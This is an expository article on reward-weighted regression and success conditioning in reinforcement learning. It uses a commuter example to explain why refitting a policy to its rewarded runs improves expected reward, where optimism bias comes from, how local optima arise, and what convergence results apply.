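# Reward-weighted regression: how repeatedly refitting a policy to its own rewarded behaviour approaches an optimal policy

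## Policies, luck and conditioning on success

Reward-weighted regression is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning to act from rewards. A program acts many times, records what it did and how well each attempt turned out, and then fits a new decision rule to the record, giving more weight to attempts that earned higher rewards. In the simplest version, the new rule imitates only the successful attempts, all weighted equally. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calls this version success conditioning and finds it in use under several names, including in robots that learn from their own filtered attempts and language models that train on their own best answers.

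Attempts succeed partly through good choices and partly through luck, and imitation can copy only the choices. For example, a commuter has to reach the office by nine and chooses each morning between the highway and the side streets. The highway is clear on 20% of mornings and the side streets are clear on 60%. The commuter arrives on time exactly when the chosen route is clear, but doesn't know these odds and so chooses by tossing a coin.

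### The basic terms

A state is a situation in which the commuter must make a decision, such as standing at the front door with the car keys, and an action is what the commuter does. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, written π(a|s). The coin toss is a policy, with π(highway|home) = 0.5. The dynamics are the environment's probabilities of moving from one state to the next after an action, written p(s′|s,a). The 20% chance of a clear highway is part of the dynamics, and the commuter's decisions cannot change it. A trajectory, written τ, is one complete run of states and actions, such as home, highway, jam, late. Its return is the total reward collected over the run, which for now is 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late.

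V(s) is the expected return from following the policy from state s, and Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For the commuter, Q(home, highway) is 0.2 and Q(home, side streets) is 0.6. The commuter flips a coin and takes each road half the time, so V(home) is 0.4. These are the standard definitions, as in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), except that Murphy also allows later rewards to count for less than earlier ones.

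Maximum-likelihood fitting chooses the policy under which the recorded actions are most probable. If the record shows the highway on 10 mornings and the side streets on 30, the best-fitting policy takes the highway a quarter of the time. In a weighted fit, each recorded action has a non-negative weight w, and the fit maximizes the sum of w · log π(a|s) over the record. Success conditioning uses a weight of 1 for success and 0 for failure. A refit fits a new policy to weighted samples from the old one, and a round consists of sampling in the real environment and then refitting.

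The last tool is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution q lies from another, p:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log [q(x) / p(x)]

It is zero when the two are equal and grows as q puts more probability where p has little. If p is the coin toss and q is a policy that takes the highway a quarter of the time, it is about 0.13, using natural logarithms.

### What conditioning on success changes

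The probability of a trajectory is a product:

p(τ) = p(s₁) · π(a₁|s₁) · p(s₂|s₁,a₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · p(s₃|s₂,a₂) · …

The first factor is the probability of the starting state. After it, policy factors and dynamics factors alternate. A learner can change only the policy factors, π. The commute has only one decision, so each morning has one policy factor and one dynamics factor. For example, the probability that the coin flip selects the highway and the highway is clear is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

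Suppose the commuter keeps a diary for 100 typical mornings and then tears out every page that records a late arrival. Fifty highway mornings leave 10 pages and fifty side-street mornings leave 30. Bayes' rule describes what the tearing does to the probabilities:

p(τ|success) = p(τ) · P(success|τ) / P(success)

In the torn diary, the share of late mornings falls to zero, and the share of each kind of on-time morning grows by a factor of 1/0.4, or 2.5. The table compares the full diary with the torn one and shows what happens when the commuter copies the torn diary's choices on the real roads.

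| Kind of morning | Coin toss, all mornings | Coin toss, on-time mornings only | Refitted policy, real roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear (on time) | 10% | 25% | 5% |
| Highway, jammed (late) | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Side streets, open (on time) | 30% | 75% | 45% |
| Side streets, blocked (late) | 20% | 0% | 30% |

Splitting the on-time column back into its two kinds of factor shows that both have moved. The policy term becomes

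π(a|s) · Q(s,a) / V(s),

which for the highway is 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.25. The dynamics term becomes

p(s′|s,a) · V(s′) / Q(s,a),

which for a clear highway is 0.2 × 1 / 0.2 = 1. (When decisions follow one another, the same ratios appear at every step, with Q and V still referring to the old policy.) So the torn diary contains better choices, with the side streets up from half to three quarters, and it also contains a highway that never jams. If it rained on some mornings and rain slowed the traffic, the surviving pages would include too few wet days as well, though nobody chose the weather.

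In this example, luck accounts for most of the change. The KL divergence of on-time mornings from ordinary ones is 0.92, of which 0.13 comes from changed choices and 0.79 from changed road conditions.

In probability theory, the altered dynamics come from a Doob transform, which takes a random process and a condition on how it ends, and builds new transition probabilities under which every run meets the condition. *Self-interacting processes via Doob conditioning* (2025) describes this as equivalent to running the original process and keeping only the runs that qualify, and says it requires an extra force acting on the process. A commuter cannot apply such a force to a highway. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) makes the same point about filtered records in general, that no policy acting in the real environment could have produced what remains once the failed attempts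 are removed. The refitted policy imitates the successful actions but, in Russo's words, "cannot re-create the luck". If the dynamics were deterministic, the last two columns of the table would agree and the problem would not arise.

### Two kinds of optimism

In this literature, optimism means counting on favourable chance events. Forecasts and choices can both be optimistic, but one can be optimistic without the other.

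The commuter tore every late day out of the diary, so a forecast based on the remaining pages puts the chance of arriving on time at 100%. On the real roads, the refitted policy arrives on time half the time. Murphy explains this "optimism bias" with a lottery, where supposing that one has won should not change one's estimate of the odds of winning. The gap between forecast and result can be large. In a gambling problem that Paster and colleagues constructed, an agent picks at random among two gambles and a safe action that always pays 1. Among the runs that earned exactly 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took a gamble that loses 2.5 on average. A policy that imitates those runs is forecast to earn 1 but earns −0.17 on average.

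The commuter's choices, however, are not optimistic so far. The surviving pages favour the side streets three to one, the same ratio as the true success rates of 0.6 and 0.2, so the highway's lucky mornings have not given it more weight than its average success rate justifies.

That changes if the commuter sets a higher bar for success. Suppose a clear highway leaves 30 minutes to spare and a jam makes the commuter 20 minutes late, while open side streets leave 10 minutes to spare and blocked ones make the commuter 5 minutes late. On average, the highway gets the commuter there 10 minutes late and the side streets 4 minutes early. If the commuter keeps only the mornings with 30 minutes to spare, all of them are highway mornings, and the refitted policy takes the highway every day despite its worse average. This is optimism in the choice, because the method selects an action for its lucky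 outcomes over one with a better average.

Published examples show the same mistake. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) compares an action that returns 10 or −10 with equal probability to one that returns 6 or 4. Choosing the action with the highest recorded return selects the first, which averages 0, over the second, which averages 5. In *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022), the same rule selects a 1% chance of 100, which averages 1, over a certain 10. The mistake matters most where bad luck is dangerous. Villaflor and colleagues work on self-driving cars, where the same turn at an intersection can end in a safe crossing or a crash, depending on what the other drivers intend.

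A demanding standard for success can help or hurt, depending on how high it is set. Russo studied a problem with 100 actions and rewards between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine of the actions average 0.5, with outcomes clustered near 0 and 1, and one reliably yields around 0.9. Keeping only runs above a moderately high threshold improved the average reward by much more than weighting runs by the reward itself, because the reliable action clears such a threshold nearly every time and the others mostly do not. A still higher threshold selected the volatile actions, and the average fell below where it had started. Whether a refit makes optimistic choices therefore depends on the rule that turns returns into weights.

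The standard statement of the problem is Levine's (2018) tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, which uses Bayes' rule to derive good actions. It attaches to each time step a yes-or-no variable meaning "this step was optimal" and conditions on every variable being yes. If the dynamics are deterministic, the resulting policy maximizes expected reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. If the dynamics involve chance, the conditioning also changes the transition probabilities and the starting state, as if the agent had some control over its environment. The resulting policies are risk-seeking, because under Levine's exponential weights one very good outcome can outweigh several likely and terrible ones. The remedy is to hold the dynamics and the starting state at their true values and let only the policy vary.

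*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) treats the tutorial as a key reference for the field but points out a shortcoming in its approach. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats the point that exact conditioning gives too much weight to unlikely favourable transitions. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) still lists "optimistic inference" among the known challenges for planning methods of this kind.

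### Keeping the choices and driving again

Levine's remedy is carried out within a calculation. The commuter can use a cruder one that needs no model of the traffic. The commuter ignores what the torn diary implies about the roads, keeps only the habit of taking the side streets three days in four, and drives for another 100 mornings, so the dynamics are those of the real roads. With the original on-time rule, about 50 of the new mornings end on time, up from 40. Five of those are highway mornings and 45 are side-street mornings, so a second refit gives a policy that takes the highway one day in ten and is on time 56% of the time. The best possible policy, taking the side streets every day, is on time 60% of the time.

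That raises the subject's central question, which is what happens in general if one repeatedly keeps only the action choices from successful or well-rewarded runs, fits a new policy to them, and runs that policy in the real environment.

A single round can achieve very little. In Russo's example, two actions succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. Starting from an even split, one round of success conditioning raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the distance to the best policy. Any substantial gain in such a case has to come from repetition. Russo leaves the analysis of repeated conditioning open, but warns that progress could stall because nothing in the procedure forces a policy to explore. For example, a commuter who never takes the train will have no train mornings in the diary to learn from, however good the train is.

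New driving also corrects an optimistic forecast more readily than an optimistic choice of route. Under the half-hour rule, the first new week on the highway will probably show that the forecast was too optimistic, because the road is clear only one day in five. But the commuter will keep choosing the highway. The commuter no longer takes the side streets, so once the mornings without half an hour to spare are torn out, every later diary will again contain only the highway.

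## Why a reward-weighted refit raises expected reward

Under the on-time rule, two refits raised the commuter's success rate from 40% to 50% and then to 56%. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) proved that a simple form of reward-weighted refitting cannot lower expected reward, even when a single refit changes the policy a great deal. Their proof maps the refit onto expectation-maximization (EM), a statistical procedure that Dempster, Laird and Rubin described in 1977.

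### Expectation-maximization

EM fits a model by maximum likelihood when some of the variables are hidden. Suppose a friend repeatedly picks one of two bent coins, A and B, at random, tosses it ten times and reports the number of heads, but never says which coin it was. If the friend named the coin each time, we could estimate how often each one lands heads by counting. We could also use Bayes' rule to find the probability that a particular report came from coin A if we already knew how often each coin lands heads.

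EM starts with a guess of how often each coin lands heads, then alternates between these two calculations. If the guess is 80% for A and 50% for B, a report of nine heads came from A with probability 0.96. The E-step calculates this probability for every report. The M-step then re-estimates both rates, counting the nine-heads report as 0.96 of a report about A and 0.04 of a report about B.

Neal and Hinton, in *A View of the EM Algorithm*, show that both steps raise the same function. If x is what the friend reported, z the hidden choice of coins, θ the model's parameters and q any distribution over z, one can write the function as

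F(q, θ) = log p(x|θ) − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z|x,θ)).

The E-step sets q equal to p(z|x,θ), which makes the KL term zero, so F equals the log-likelihood. The M-step then changes θ to raise F, so the new F is at least as high as the old log-likelihood. The KL divergence is never negative, so the new log-likelihood is at least as high as the new F, and therefore at least as high as the old log-likelihood.

### Reward as a likelihood

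Dayan and Hinton treat reward as a likelihood. The observation is that the learner succeeded, and the hidden variable is what it did.

This is easiest to see if returns lie between 0 and 1. After a run with a return of 0.25, one could draw a lot that has a 25% chance of saying "success". Russo uses this device to extend results about success and failure to graded rewards. The overall probability of success is then the policy's expected return, written J(π):

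J(π) = Σ p(τ) · R(τ),

where R(τ) is the return of trajectory τ and the sum runs over all trajectories. The policy that makes "success" most likely is therefore also the policy with the highest expected return. If returns run up to some larger maximum, dividing them all by it changes nothing in what follows.

The E-step asks which trajectories probably lie behind a success. Bayes' rule gives

q(τ) = p(τ) · R(τ) / J(π).

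For the commuter, q is the torn diary. The M-step fits a new policy to q by maximum likelihood, which is the reward-weighted refit.

### The bound, line by line

Call the new policy π′ and its trajectory probabilities p′(τ). The proof compares its expected return with the old one:

J(π′) / J(π) = Σ p′(τ) · R(τ) / J(π)

J(π′) / J(π) ≥ Σ q(τ) · p′(τ) / p(τ)

log [J(π′) / J(π)] ≥ Σ q(τ) · log [p′(τ) / p(τ)]

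The first line is the definition of J(π′), divided by J(π). The second comes from multiplying and dividing each term by p(τ), then writing p(τ) · R(τ) / J(π) as q(τ). The two sides are equal unless the new policy can produce trajectories that the old one never could. The right-hand sum omits those trajectories, which can only make it smaller because rewards are not negative.

The third line uses Jensen's inequality. Because the logarithm's curve bends downwards, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. For example, the average of 1 and 4 is 2.5, whose logarithm is 0.92, while the logarithms of 1 and 4 average 0.69.

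The last sum is the reward-weighted log-likelihood of the new policy minus that of the old one. It is zero if the policy stays the same, so a refit that maximizes it makes it at least zero, and J(π′) is therefore at least J(π).

p′(τ) and p(τ) contain the same dynamics factors, which cancel in the bound's ratio and leave only the policies' action probabilities. A learner can therefore maximize the bound without knowing how the environment works. Dayan and Hinton considered choices that are rewarded immediately. Peters and Kober (2009) extended the argument to whole episodes while teaching robot arms to move.

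The last sum also equals KL(q‖p) − KL(q‖p′). In the commuter example, the torn diary's KL divergence is 0.92 from the coin toss and 0.79 from the refitted policy, which matches the diary's choices and differs only in road conditions. The difference of 0.13 means the success rate must rise by a factor of at least e^0.13, or 1.14, to at least 45.6%. It actually rises to 50%.

A policy that could reproduce q completely, luck included, would do much better. Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux (2020), in *An operator view of policy gradient methods*, calculate its expected return as

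J(π) · (1 + Var(R) / J(π)²),

where Var(R) is the variance of the return under the old policy. For the commuter this is 0.4 × 2.5, or 100%, the same overoptimistic forecast that the torn diary gave. Ghosh and colleagues therefore separate the reweighting from the fitting, since a poor fit could lose everything that reweighting gained. The bound rules this out for a maximum-likelihood fit that uses the reward itself as the weight.

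### What the proof needs

Rewards must not be negative, because q would otherwise contain negative probabilities. The objective could also have no maximum, because a negative weight multiplied by log π(a|s) grows without limit as the action's probability approaches zero. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that removing runs with negative rewards restores an upper limit. But *Efficient iterative policy optimization* (Le Roux, 2016) warns that removing them loses the guarantee that expected return will improve.

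Adding a constant to every reward so that none is negative keeps the guarantee and doesn't change which policy is best, but it slows learning. Le Roux shows that adding a constant β is equivalent to subtracting β · KL(p‖p′) from the quantity the fit maximizes, which holds the new policy close to the old one. If late mornings score 1 and on-time mornings score 2, the commuter still takes the highway 43% of the time after the first refit. The success rate rises from 40% to only 42.9%, whereas scores of 0 and 1 would raise it to 50%. A single run with a very bad outcome can slow learning, because making its reward non-negative requires adding a large constant to every reward.

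The proof also assumes exact averages over everything the old policy might do, so refitting to a short diary can lower the expected reward. If the commuter tries each road once, there is an 8% chance that the highway is clear and the side streets are blocked. In that case, the refitted policy takes the highway every day, and the success rate falls to 20%.

Any new policy that makes the last sum positive has a higher expected return than the old one, even if it is far from the best fit. If the commuter moves only from 50% side streets to 60%, the sum is 0.08 and the success rate rises to 44%. This matters for neural networks because training rarely reaches the exact maximum. Ghosh and colleagues equate such partial fits with the incremental form of EM that Neal and Hinton justified.

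A positive sum is also not necessary for an improvement. Le Roux uses the fact that x is never less than 1 + log x to derive a slightly weaker bound, without the logarithm on the left. This bound equals the expected return at the old policy and has the same slope there, but the gap widens as the new policy moves away. A large change can therefore raise the return even where the bound no longer guarantees an increase.

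### The relative payoff procedure

Dayan and Hinton's proof concerns the relative payoff procedure, which Hinton had described earlier in *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (1989). The procedure trains a neural network whose connections are random switches. On each trial, every switch closes independently with its own probability, and the whole network receives one non-negative reward. After many trials, the procedure sets each switch's probability of closing to the share of the total reward that the network received while that switch was closed.

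A reward-weighted fit produces this share. If a fraction r of the reward came with the switch closed, the fit chooses p to maximize r · log p + (1 − r) · log(1 − p), which is largest at p = r. In 1989 Hinton knew of no proof that the procedure increases expected reward, since it can change the probabilities by large amounts, but he wrote that "in practice it always works". The EM argument later proved that it does increase expected reward.

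Hinton also noticed that the procedure describes a simple form of natural selection. Suppose each new individual takes each of its genes from a randomly chosen member of the previous generation, then either survives or dies. The frequency of a gene variant among the survivors is the fraction of them that carry it. If survival is the reward, this is the relative payoff rule. The bound therefore implies that, in a very large population under constant conditions, the average chance of survival never falls from one generation to the next.

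Hinton promised only a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change can improve. For example, suppose a learner makes two binary choices and uses the same probability p of choosing 1 for both. The payoff is 4 if both choices are 1, 2 if both are 0, and 1 if they differ. The expected payoff is

J(p) = 4p² + 2(1 − p)² + 2p(1 − p) = 4p² − 2p + 2.

When the choices differ, half of them are 1s, so the new probability is

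p′ = [4p² + p(1 − p)] / J(p) = (3p² + p) / (4p² − 2p + 2).

The table follows the procedure from two starting points.

| Refits so far | p, starting at 0.5 | Expected payoff | p, starting at 0.2 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 2.00 | 0.200 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 2.31 | 0.182 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 0.777 | 2.86 | 0.159 | 1.78 |
| 3 | 0.905 | 3.46 | 0.132 | 1.81 |
| 4 | 0.970 | 3.82 | 0.102 | 1.84 |
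| Limit | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The expected reward rises with every refit in both cases, as the proof implies. But the learner that starts at p = 0.2 ends with an expected reward of 2, half the maximum. At p = 0.2, a choice of 1 is usually paired with a 0, so its average reward is 1.6, compared with 1.8 for a choice of 0. Refitting therefore makes 1s rarer, which lowers their average reward further.

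The dividing point is p = 0.25, where both choices give an average reward of 1.75. A learner that starts there never moves, even though no other value of p gives a lower expected reward. So a learner whose expected reward never falls can end up at the best policy, at a local optimum that is not the best policy, or at the worst policy. The learner gets stuck here because both choices must share one probability and vary independently. It would not get stuck if it could set the probability of each of the four combinations separately.

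### Matching a moving target

Setting probabilities equal to shares of reward may seem a strange way to maximize reward, because psychologists regard similar behaviour as a mistake. *Matching and maximizing are two ends of a spectrum* (Seung, 2004) describes the matching law, under which an animal divides its choices between alternatives in proportion to the income it has received from each. Seung notes that this does not maximize reward and is therefore hard to explain as rational foraging. Rivas (2011) studies a related habit, choosing each action with the probability that it is the best one, and also classes it as suboptimal.

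The learner at p = 0.25 satisfies the matching law exactly, because a quarter of its choices are 1s and those choices produce a quarter of its total reward.

A commuter who matched the first diary's three-to-one split and stopped there would be on time only half the time. The relative payoff procedure instead calculates a new target after each round. The side streets succeed three times as often as the highway, so each refit triples the odds of choosing them, from 1:1 to 3:1, 9:1 and 27:1. The third refit raises the success rate to 58.6%, and further refits bring it closer to the maximum of 60%.

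Sabes and Jordan, in *Reinforcement Learning by Probability Matching*, studied a target distribution that does not change as the policy changes. They gave each output a target probability proportional to exp(r/T), where r is its average reward and T is the temperature. At T = 1, the commuter's target would be to take the side streets on 60% of mornings, and matching it exactly would succeed 44% of the time. Lowering T to 0.1 raises that share of mornings to 98%. They state that even an exact match does not maximize expected reward at any temperature above zero.

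They valued the mismatch early in training because it kept the learner exploring. In one experiment, a network with two specialist units had to learn the absolute value function. Their method at T = 1 succeeded in all 50 trials, after about 6,000 steps on average. REINFORCE, a standard method that follows the slope of expected reward, succeeded in 48% of trials and took about 77,000 steps when it did, because it usually stopped using one of the two units too early. A refit towards a moving target does not preserve exploration in this way, because the target gives zero probability to any action the current policy never takes, and the probability it gives to rarely tried actions can shrink quickly.

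### The first step is a policy gradient

REINFORCE belongs to a family called policy gradient methods. The learner runs its policy, estimates which small change to the policy's parameters would raise expected return fastest, makes that change, and runs the new policy. If θ stands for the parameters, the direction is

∇J = Σ p(τ) · R(τ) · ∇ log p(τ),

where ∇ means the slope with respect to θ. A refit also has a slope, since a computer usually carries out the fit in many small steps. At the old policy that slope is Σ q(τ) · ∇ log p(τ). Because q is p · R divided by J, this equals ∇J / J. Russo proves this for success conditioning and concludes that the first step of a refit is a REINFORCE step, apart from its size.

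The next step on the same data is different. The commuter's fit maximizes 0.75 · log p + 0.25 · log(1 − p), where p is now the probability of taking the side streets. The table compares this objective's slope with the true slope of log J, which a learner could estimate only by driving again.

| Probability of side streets | Slope of the refit on the first diary | True slope of log J |
|---|---|---|
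| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.80 |

The two slopes are equal at the start. Once the commuter takes the side streets 75% of the time, further fitting to the first diary brings no more improvement, although driving on them more often still would. REINFORCE collects new runs after every step, while a refit takes many steps on the same runs. Russo regards this as a practical advantage of refitting, because running a policy and judging the results often requires far more resources than further fitting.

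A learner can also get more out of old runs by reweighting them. To correct for the change of policy, Le Roux multiplies each old run's reward by p′(τ)/p(τ), the run's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. After the first refit, the commuter would count each of the 10 surviving highway pages as half a page and each of the 30 side-street pages as one and a half. That gives 5 against 45, the same result as another 100 typical mornings of driving. If the original mornings were unrepresentative, reweighting would not correct for that. Le Roux needed this method for online advertising, where a company could introduce a new policy only every few hours or days. In tests on balancing a pole on a moving cart, repeated reweighting improved performance until the estimates became too noisy.

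Qin and Springenberg (2025) apply the same reasoning to language models in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*. They show that when rewards are sparse, training on filtered answers maximizes a lower bound on expected reward. They also show that adding importance weights, which correct for such differences in probability, tightens this bound. One of their models scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition.

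The factor 1/J does not change the direction of the step when there is only one task, but with many tasks it changes their relative importance. *RL2ML* (2026) explains that averaging over the successful samples for each question estimates the slope of the logarithm of the success probability. A question that a model answers correctly 1% of the time then gets a weight of 100, and one it answers correctly half the time gets a weight of 2. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this logarithm as the training objective and treats ordinary expected reward as its first-order approximation. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the effect as giving more weight to inputs where success is rare.

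### How fast the reward rises

Hinton's 1989 paper also contains a version of the procedure that adjusts the switches slightly after every trial. If E₁ is the average reward with a switch closed and E₀ the average with it open, the expected adjustment is

ε · p · (1 − p) · (E₁ − E₀),

where ε is a small step size that someone has to choose. The full relative payoff update has the same form with ε = 1/J. A refit therefore sets its own step size, which Peters and Kober count as a major advantage over gradient methods in robotics, where a suitable step size can be hard to find.

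The automatic step can still be small. Suppose there are 12 binary choices and the reward is the number of 1s. The weight on each choice then includes the reward from the other 11, which acts much like an added constant. Each refit closes a twelfth of the remaining distance to 1, so starting from p = 0.5, the first refit moves each probability to 0.542, and after 12 refits each is about 0.82. With a single choice, one refit would move the probability all the way to 1.

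These figures assume exact averages. In real trials, the other choices also add noise, and Hinton compares the learner to a person trying to judge a day's work from the gross national product. Dayan and Hinton's proof guarantees that expected reward does not fall, but it does not guarantee any minimum rate of improvement. A learner in the two-choice problem can improve at every round and still finish with half the available reward.

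## The update when decisions follow one another

The learner that ended with half the available reward had to use a single probability for two different choices. Learning is still difficult when a policy can set its action probabilities separately in every state, because the value of an early action depends on the decisions that come after it, and every refit changes those decisions.

### A commute with two decisions

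Suppose the commuter, starting at home (state 1), can either drive (action A), which gets them to work on time on half of all mornings, or go for the train (action B). The train runs on 60% of mornings, and on the others the commuter is late. From the downtown station (state 2), walking (action c) always gets the commuter to work on time, while waiting for the bus (action d) does so 20% of the time. The best policy is to take the train and walk, which succeeds 60% of the time.

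The commuter starts by tossing a coin for each decision. In 100 typical mornings, the commuter drives 50 times and arrives on time 25 times. On the other 50 mornings, the commuter tries the train and reaches the station 30 times. From there, all 15 walks get the commuter to work on time, but only 3 of the 15 waits for the bus do. The torn diary therefore has 43 pages, 25 for drives and 18 for train journeys. The refitted policy takes the train on 18 mornings out of 43, or 42%, and walks from the station 83% of the time.

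After the first refit, the policy therefore takes the train less often, although the best policy takes it every day. This change correctly reflects results under the old policy, where the commuter waits for the bus half the time and so gets to work on time on only 36% of the mornings that start with the train, compared with 50% when driving.

### The closed form

The same counting works for any number of states. If π′ is the new policy, the logarithm of a trajectory's probability is a sum:

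log p′(τ) = log p(s₁) + Σ log π′(aₜ|sₜ) + Σ log p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

Only the middle sum contains the new policy, so the dynamics drop out of the fit, as they did from Dayan and Hinton's bound.

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, weight each action by the return collected from that step onwards. Averaged over everything that can happen after action a in state s, this weight is Q(s,a). The fit therefore maximizes

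Σ d(s) · Σ π(a|s) · Q(s,a) · log π′(a|s),

where the first sum runs over states, the second over actions, and d(s) measures how often the old policy visits state s. Each state has its own term, so the learner can maximize each term separately. As in the relative payoff procedure, the best probability for an action is its share of the total weight. The weights in state s add up to V(s), which gives

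π′(a|s) = π(a|s) · Q(s,a) / V(s).

The visit frequency d(s) cancels, so the same update formula applies to rarely and frequently visited states. Štrupl and colleagues prove the formula for positive rewards with discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is below 1.

The dynamics still affect the update, because Q and V are averages over what the real environment does. The commuter doesn't need to know how reliable the train is, because the torn diary has no pages from the 20 mornings without a train, and that alone reduces the train's share by the right amount.

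The choice of weight matters if rewards arrive during a run. Weighting each action by the whole run's return would include rewards collected before the action. The action cannot have affected those rewards, so they behave like a constant added to every weight, which slows learning. If the only reward comes at the end, the return from the action onward equals the whole run's return.

With success or failure at the end, Q and V are probabilities of success, and Bayes' rule gives the formula without any fitting:

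P(a|s, success) = P(a|s) · P(success|s,a) / P(success|s) = π(a|s) · Q(s,a) / V(s)

Brun and Sun (2026) point out in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that exact success conditioning and exact reward-weighted regression are therefore the same update.

### No state's value falls

Suppose the commuter follows the new policy for one decision and the old policy from then on. The expected return from state s is then

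Σ π′(a|s) · Q(s,a) = Σ π(a|s) · Q(s,a)² / V(s) = V(s) + Var(Q) / V(s),

where Var(Q) is the variance of Q(s,a) over the old policy's choices in that state. The last step uses the fact that the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. A variance is never negative, so one new decision cannot lower the value of any state.

Suppose the commuter makes two new decisions before going back to the old policy. The first leads to a next state, where one more new decision is worth at least as much as following the old policy straight away. Two new decisions are therefore worth at least as much as one, three at least as much as two, and so on. A policy that makes every decision in the new way is therefore worth at least V(s) + Var(Q)/V(s) in every state.

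Štrupl and colleagues add that a state's value strictly increases if Q differs among the actions the old policy takes there, and that no Q(s,a) falls. Brun and Sun prove that no value falls even if some rewards are zero or there is no discounting, two cases that Štrupl and colleagues also treat. Brun and Sun's proof requires every state to have a positive value at the start and excludes problems in which a policy could loop forever while collecting rewards.

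This result guarantees that the expected return from every state does not fall, including states the policy seldom reaches, whereas Dayan and Hinton's bound covers only the expected return over whole runs. The result requires each state's action probabilities to be set separately, because a policy that must use the same probabilities in several states can improve in one and get worse in another.

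The table follows the commuter through five refits.

| Refits so far | Probability of train | Probability of walking from station | Success rate if taking the train | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.360 | 0.430 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.833 | 0.520 | 0.508 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.962 | 0.582 | 0.535 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.992 | 0.596 | 0.545 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.998 | 0.599 | 0.551 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.555 |

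The first refit raises the overall success rate by 7.8 percentage points, of which only 1.1 come from the changed choice at home and 6.7 from better choices at the station. The train becomes the better option once the commuter walks from the station more than 79% of the time, which is already true after one refit. From then on, the probability of taking the train rises, but it does not pass its starting level until the fourth refit.

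The probability of taking the train tends to 1, but slowly. Walking succeeds five times as often as waiting for the bus, so each refit multiplies the odds of walking by five. Taking the train and walking succeeds only 1.2 times as often as driving, so the odds of taking the train grow by at most a fifth per refit and reach nine to one only at the sixteenth refit.

### The states in successful runs

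In the torn diary, the commuter reached the station every morning that began with the train. On new mornings that begin with the train, the commuter will reach it only 60% of the time. The successful runs therefore misrepresent where the refitted policy will take the commuter.

Russo warns against confusing the two and gives a formula for the first. If d(s) is now the average number of visits to state s per run of the old policy, the average among its successful runs is

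d⁺(s) = d(s) · V(s) / J(π).

The old policy reaches the station on 30% of all mornings and 42% of on-time mornings. The refitted policy reaches it on only 25% of mornings, because it goes for the train less often and cannot make more trains run. One would have expected an increase from looking at the successful runs.

Successful runs can visit states in different proportions from the refitted policy. This makes no difference if the fit is exact, because the update in each state does not depend on how often the runs visited it. An approximate fit, however, gives most weight to the states that the successful runs visited most. Suppose a cancelled train leaves a commuter on the platform with a decision to make and, under the old policy, a 1% chance of still arriving on time. The platform then appears in fewer than one in 200 of the on-time mornings, but the refitted policy ends up there on 17%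 of mornings, about 36 times as often. A policy fitted to the on-time mornings could therefore behave badly on the platform with hardly any effect on its training loss.

Russo shows that if the fitted policy's loss per run exceeds the lowest possible loss by Δ, its success rate differs from that of the exact refit by at most √(MΔ/2). Here M is the largest ratio, over all states, of visits under the refitted policy to visits in successful runs. (Russo's main text inverts this ratio, but the proof uses it as given here.) With an excess loss of 0.001, the bound is 2.2 percentage points if M is 1, and 13.5 points in the platform example. M is always 1 when the dynamics are deterministic, as they are for a language model that writes by appending tokens (fragments of text) one at a time.

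### Three equal quantities

The proof of improvement also shows that one new decision gains Var(Q)/V(s)² relative to V(s). This ratio is the square of Q's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its average. Russo calls the ratio action-influence. It is zero if the old policy's actions all do equally well or if the policy takes only one action, and large if the choice of action strongly affects the outcome.

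The same number measures how far the policy moves. The chi-squared divergence between the new and old policies in a state is

χ²(π′‖π) = Σ π(a|s) · [π′(a|s)/π(a|s) − 1]².

Under the update, π′(a|s)/π(a|s) equals Q(s,a)/V(s). Subtracting 1 gives (Q(s,a) − V(s))/V(s), and the average of its square over actions drawn from π is Var(Q)/V(s)². So in every state, the relative gain from one new decision, the chi-squared change in the policy and the action-influence all equal Var(Q)/V(s)².

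At home, the two values of Q are 0.50 and 0.36, with an average of 0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.07. The squared ratio of the standard deviation to the average is 0.027, so the changed choice at home gives a gain of 2.7%. At the station, the values are 1 and 0.2 and the squared ratio is 0.44, so the success rate from there rises by 44%, from 0.6 to 0.867.

Refitting improves the policy only slightly when actions are nearly equal, because the relative gain is the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the average. For Russo's two nearly equal actions, the standard deviation is 1% of the average, so the relative gain is one part in 10,000.

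Russo proposes using the identity as a check before deployment, since it needs no new runs. Computing the chi-squared change requires only the two policies' action probabilities in states from successful runs the learner already has. One adds up the change over the states of each run and averages the totals over runs. The calculation has to use the probabilities of all the actions in each state. Using only the action taken would bias the result, because the actions in successful runs follow the new distribution rather than the old one.

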